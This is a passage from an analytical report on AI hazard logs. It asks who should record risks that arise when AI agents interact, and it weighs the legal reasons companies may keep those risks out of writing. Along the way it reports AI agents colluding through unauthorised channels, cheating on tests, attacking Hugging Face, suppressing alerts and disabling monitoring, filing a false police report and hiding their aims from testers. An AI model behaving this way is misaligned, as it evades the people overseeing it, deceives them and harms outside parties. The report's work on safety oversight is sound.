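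European Union rules on railway risk assessment (Regulation 402/2013) require the companies concerned to identify hazards that arise between them together, and the company proposing the change coordinates the work. A company that can't put a safety measure in place itself can pass the hazard to one that can, if the other agrees. The first company can't mark the hazard as controlled in its own records until the other has assessed the risk and everyone concerned has accepted the solution.

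AI companies could copy this last rule fairly easily. Under it, the team running the shared service would have had to confirm that the agents were isolated before OpenAI's model team could close the row "cheats on tests when it gets stuck" on those grounds.

The rule works less well when the parties have no prior relationship. Train operators know in advance whose track they will use, and someone proposes each change, but two shops' pricing agents can interact without anyone having proposed it. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners is a closer parallel. When two aircraft converge, their systems coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend. This works with equipment from rival manufacturers because international standards specify in advance how the systems interact.

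Those standards still didn't settle whether pilots should follow a controller or their equipment when the two disagreed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although its equipment was advising a climb, and the other crew was descending as its own equipment advised. International rules later made clear that pilots should follow the equipment. AI agents don't yet have a comparable standard for how they should behave when they interact.

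### Who should own the entry

In the July incident, OpenAI developed the models, set up the test environment, launched the agents and ran the shared service, although others had created the test. It still lost track of the hazard between its own teams. Settling who owns a hazard is harder when separate companies hold these roles.

The model developer is the obvious first candidate to record these risks, because only it can change a tendency in every copy of the model. OpenAI trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that this collaboration then spread to improvised channels. Its review of one training run found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The main objection is that a developer doesn't know which other agents its model will interact with. Developers also publish very little about how their models behave in groups. Anderson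 found almost no multi-agent tests in their system cards, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated contest between vending businesses.

European rules only partly push developers to record risks that arise between AI agents. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, not to AI systems. It tells those providers to consider the systems that others can foreseeably build around a model, and it lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. A model developer could therefore log "may collude" under the Code, but a company that connects forty agents into a sales team has no duties under it unless the company also provides such a model.

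That company, the system builder, can test the whole team before anyone uses it, and it decides which agent sees what. It would have been the right owner for the hazards that Shen and colleagues found, although it might struggle to remove them, since the gap varied little across 90 ways of organising the agents. However, a builder can be expected to log hazards only for the groups it designs, and OpenAI set up its run of ExploitGym so that there would be no group.

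The deployer, such as a shop that lets an agent set its prices, knows what the agent is for and can switch it off, but it sees only its own side of the interaction. If two shops compared how their agents set prices so that they could log the risk of collusion, they might be accused of colluding.

A platform is whoever runs the marketplace or shared service where agents interact. It can see both sides of an interaction, and can limit what agents exchange or shut the service down. Its incentives are the main difficulty, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices rise. Agents can also move elsewhere. METR found that a small part of the OpenAI agents' communication took place outside the main board.

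A regulator has no such stake and can demand records from everyone involved. The objection is that it would usually arrive late and understand less. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and left many questions out of scope, even with the company's cooperation. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether copies of a model colluded in an incident, and accepts that a full investigation could take months. Few regulators could investigate every unusual pattern of prices that thoroughly.

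The last candidate is an industry-wide register to which companies would report hazards and near misses. It could reveal patterns that no single company can see. Anderson notes that copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, in the same summer as the OpenAI incident. But nobody would be required to act on the entries in a shared register. The Osprey's hazards stayed open for years even though one programme office kept the list, and a shared list would probably do worse.

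The platform seems the best default owner of the entry, because it is the only party that can both see the interaction and change it the same day. It would need the developer to report how similar the agents are likely to be, and neither the platform nor the developer should be able to close the entry alone. For the two pricing agents, the marketplace would open an entry when it noticed prices rising together, and would ask each shop separately which model it used. If the marketplace profits from the rise, or the shops sell through their own websites and no marketplace exists, the competition authority would have to open the entry instead.

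## Do companies have reasons to keep such risks out of writing?

A marketplace that profits from rising prices has a financial reason not to log them as a hazard. An AI developer's reasons are mostly legal. For example, if the head of security wanted to write, "We cannot rule out that the coding agent could copy itself to a server outside the company," a company lawyer might suggest discussing it in a meeting instead, because a jury could later read that sentence.

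### How an entry reaches a courtroom

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, covers emails, chat messages and hazard logs as well as formal reports. A government can often subpoena documents before it sues. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on the company at the end of September.

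A company that expects a lawsuit must also keep its existing records. Fifteen states have put pressure on OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office presents this as a call for transparency and accountability, while Park, writing for the news site Forkast, describes a formal demand meant to preserve evidence. Deleting an awkward entry at that stage can do more damage than the entry itself, since a judge may let the jury assume that the missing material was damaging. Any temptation to leave a risk out is therefore strongest before the first accident.

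An old log entry matters in court because it is good evidence that someone foresaw the kind of harm that later occurred. To win an ordinary negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. The company need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events, only the general kind of harm.

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Courts rarely do this calculation, but the reasoning is influential. Suppose a company left out a safeguard that would have cost $2 million, and its log recorded a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so a plaintiff could use the company's own figures to argue that it was negligent.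 If the likelihood cell is blank, the two sides have to hire experts to argue about P.

A lawyer might therefore prefer a blank cell even when the engineers have a reasonable estimate. The problem is worse for a team that follows Wisakanto and colleagues' rule of recording the highest estimate left after discussion, because a jury could take that cautious figure for what the company really believed.

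Leaving the cell blank is not a complete defence, because a company can also be liable for risks it should have known about. A written record that the company knew of a risk matters more when a jury considers punishment. In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety. An entry left open for nine years without action would be strong evidence of that, whereas one that led promptly to new controls would help the company. A sensible company would respond by acting on its entries, but it would cost less to write fewer of them.

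American evidence rules add to the imbalance. They generally stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. A risk assessment written before the accident has no such general protection.

### What legal privilege protects

Privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. It protects the communication but not the facts in it. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that the coding agent holds certain passwords, the other side can't demand the message, but it can ask the engineer under oath whether the agent held them. A related rule protects documents that people prepare because they expect litigation.

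Neither rule suits a hazard log, because engineers keep it as part of their ordinary work. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the incident from a security firm. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to hand the report over, largely because it would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Copying a lawyer into every log entry would probably not protect the log from disclosure, for the same reason.

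A company could ask its lawyers for a separate, privileged analysis of its worst hazards. But sharing that analysis widely weakens the claim to privilege, so the engineers who could fix a hazard might never read it.

### The missing notes at General Motors

General Motors (GM) is a documented case of fear of lawyers affecting safety records. Some of its small cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. For years, staff treated this as an inconvenience to customers. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after engineers first noticed the problem, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

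Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. In a 2008 training presentation, GM also told staff to avoid dozens of words in writing, such as "defect", which they were to replace with "does not perform to design".

The case shows that staff may stop writing things down because they think lawyers want them to, even if no lawyer has said so. It doesn't show that better notes would have led to an earlier recall. Valukas also blamed engineers who didn't understand that the airbags depended on the switch, and committees that passed the problem around without solving it.

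The missing notes did not protect GM either. In 2013, an engineer working for a dead driver's family compared old and new switches and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. GM later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. Nobody has published comparable evidence about an AI company's hazard log.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not ordinary negligence, but foreseeability still supports its allegation that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public. Boone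 (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Much of California's argument relies on OpenAI's own publications and policies. The state points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it broke its own internal policies. Boone reports that Bonta also cites two more recent publications. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the state built part of its case from what OpenAI had disclosed.

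OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident. OpenAI may be right that it is being singled out, but that doesn't help it much on foreseeability, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable if every major lab has identified it.

OpenAI could make the narrower argument that it expected individual agents to misbehave but not hundreds of them to organise. In the summary by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the models were told to hack but weren't told to break into another company. The argument might work if the court defines the foreseeable harm narrowly. No court has tested the allegations yet.

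California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If so, OpenAI was reluctant to hand over its records, but that doesn't show it was reluctant to make them. Somebody must have recorded the events, or reconstructed them later, to count them.

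Florida's earlier suit is closer to what a cautious lawyer would fear. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people on committing crimes, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the safety staff. The attorney general wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. An executive who expected that sort of claim might prefer to hear about a risk in conversation rather than in writing.

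The wording of a log can matter too. Four days before California sued, a group of non-profits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint uses "loss of control" for events as small as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. A company that logged a one-night escape under that heading would be using the plaintiffs' own term, while a company that reserved the term for permanent loss could truthfully say it had never had a case. Because the definition is disputed, a company has a legal reason to choose the narrow one, even if the broad one would be more useful to its engineers.

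These lawsuits show that AI companies have a reason to write less down, but not that any has done so. If anything, they show how much OpenAI did write down. But plaintiffs can only quote what was written, so the cases would look much the same if other warnings had gone unrecorded.

### The cost of leaving a risk out

Securities law gives companies a reason to put risks in writing. Before selling shares to the American public, a company has to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When judging a possible event, courts weigh its probability and its size together, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material. If the company leaves out a material fact that it had to disclose, investors can sue without proving that it meant to mislead them. Lawyers tend to include extra warnings because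 adding one costs almost nothing compared with a lawsuit.

Companies have to know whether something has already happened before they warn investors that it might. In 2023 an appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a warning that people might misuse its users' data. The shareholders alleged that the company knew somebody already had. If an AI company's log shows that an agent has escaped, its lawyers can't safely tell investors only that an agent could escape. An accurate log helps the lawyers avoid that mistake, but if they make it anyway, the log would also help investors prove it.

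Company directors have their own reason to want records. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and the Florida Attorney General's Office describes OpenAI Group, OpenAI's commercial arm, as a Delaware corporation. In 2015, a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people. Delaware's highest court later allowed a shareholder's suit against the directors to proceed, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Directors of an AI company who had no record of discussing loss of control could face the same argument.

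A written assessment can also support a company's defence by showing that it considered the hazard, took some precautions and had reasons for rejecting others. A company with no records has to rely on its employees' memories. California and the EU also impose duties to publish and assess, which make complete silence difficult for the largest developers.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

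Before the filing, journalists wondered how lawyers would word the risk of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock version of the wording. The State of AI, a small news site, expected a "translation" into more conventional language, but warned that playing the risk down could be dangerous because Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had already spoken publicly. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The company gains very little by omitting a risk that one of its employees has already described publicly under his own name.

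In the end, Anthropic described such risks directly in its S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern Anthropic acknowledges some people inside the company share. Anthropic also warns that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that research, plant weaknesses in the training of later models or operate outside its controls. It adds that models have become better at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

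The warning about internal use gives a hazard, a cause and several consequences, much like the safety team's row for its coding agent. But the passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote don't include a likelihood, an owner or a trigger. Anthropic's safety documents are more specific.

| | Prospectus | Risk report and system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Advanced AI in general, including future models | Particular Claude models |
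| Likelihood | "Could" | "Low" for catastrophic harm from misalignment |
| Limits of testing | Ability to measure alignment may decline | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| Purpose | Warning investors | Judging whether the risk from a model is acceptable |

The two accounts are compatible. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence. But the incentives behind the accounts differ, because a company preparing a prospectus has good reason to mention every danger, while a company assessing its own finished model has good reason to conclude that it can use the model. Readers who saw only one account could get quite different impressions of how worried Anthropic is, depending on which one they saw.

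Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Lawyers would have had reason to leave that figure out of the prospectus whether or not they believed it, because a critic can attack a number more easily than the word "could". The prospectus also warns that Anthropic might fail to keep important staff, and without likelihoods, investors can't tell which of the two risks the company considers more probable. Securities law can therefore lead a company to write down a speculative risk without giving engineers anything they could use. The prospectus also doesn't show whether Anthropic's internal log has an entry for AI destroying humanity.

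### Private fears and the Preparedness team

A frank entry can also alarm the people who read it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would put profit first.

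OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

The report has enough sources to be fairly good evidence that the worry is common, although people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. It is weak evidence about what goes into hazard logs. Employees might speak anonymously because they are afraid to put their fears in writing, but they might equally have written everything down, lost the argument and then gone to a reporter.

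A company that fears leaks can restrict who reads its log. This may be more likely than leaving risks out, since nothing has to be omitted. But an engineer who can't see the entry about self-copying won't know that an unexplained computing job is one of its triggers.

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is also about who can see the whole list of risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up the team weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet, which had repeated the claim, said it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

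Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now lead the separate subjects. The three areas OpenAI named are its three tracked categories. Long-range autonomy and replication aren't among them, although a short statement to a journalist needn't be complete. If nobody's job covers a risk that falls between subjects, it can go unrecorded without anyone wanting to hide it. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that companies have a motive to keep risks out of writing.

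### Penalties, whistleblowers and the "no admission" recital

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published framework. The main duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. If a company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a candid assessment will add $500 million to a court judgment, the expected cost of candour is $5 million, which is more than even a certain penalty of $1 million. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

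The whistleblower rules may do more, because an entry is harder to suppress if the person who proposed it can report its absence. A large developer must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. It must not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

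But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving one another messages might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The protections also don't cover talking to a news outlet such as Axios. The danger must be "specific", and an employee worried about loss of control may not be able to describe one that is.

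To reduce the fear of reporting, the EU's Code of Practice states in a recital that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps clarify how the AI Office should treat a report, but the recital concerns incidents, so it doesn't directly cover an entry about something that hasn't happened. It also can't stop an American court from admitting the report as evidence, and a plaintiff doesn't need an admission of fault if the report shows what the company knew.

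### Confidential reporting and outside assessors

Aviation has stronger protection for people who report hazards. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge a few weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. After the crash, the American government launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

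AI companies could share near misses, such as a model that almost escaped from a test, through a similar body. Keeping the reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because only a handful of companies have models capable of some of these incidents, and details of the test might identify the company. The aviation scheme also mainly protects individuals from their regulator, whereas an AI company's lawyers worry about lawsuits against the company.

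American hospitals have a protection closer to what those lawyers would want. Under a 2005 federal law, analyses that a hospital prepares for an approved patient safety organisation are largely unavailable to people who sue it, although patients' medical records remain available. Legislators could similarly protect the likelihood estimate and the discussion of causes in an AI hazard log, so that a team could be frank about both. Courts could still see the record of what happened and which controls were in place. The objection is that injured people would lose some of the best evidence of what a company knew. Legislators could partly meet that objection by ending the protection if the company left an entry open without acting on it.

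An outside assessor could check a log without publishing it. Reading the entries wouldn't reveal which events had been left out, so the assessor should look through other records, such as monitoring alerts, staff messages and incident reports, pick some events that plainly deserved an entry, and check whether each was logged. If the company had failed to log 20 per cent of such events, a random sample of 20 would include at least one unlogged event about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰).

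The check would reveal gaps but not the reasons for them, so the assessor would also have to ask the people involved why they hadn't opened an entry. The check would also miss worries that people only discussed aloud, as at GM. The assessor needs enough independence and time to read the records properly, which the Nimrod's adviser failed to do.
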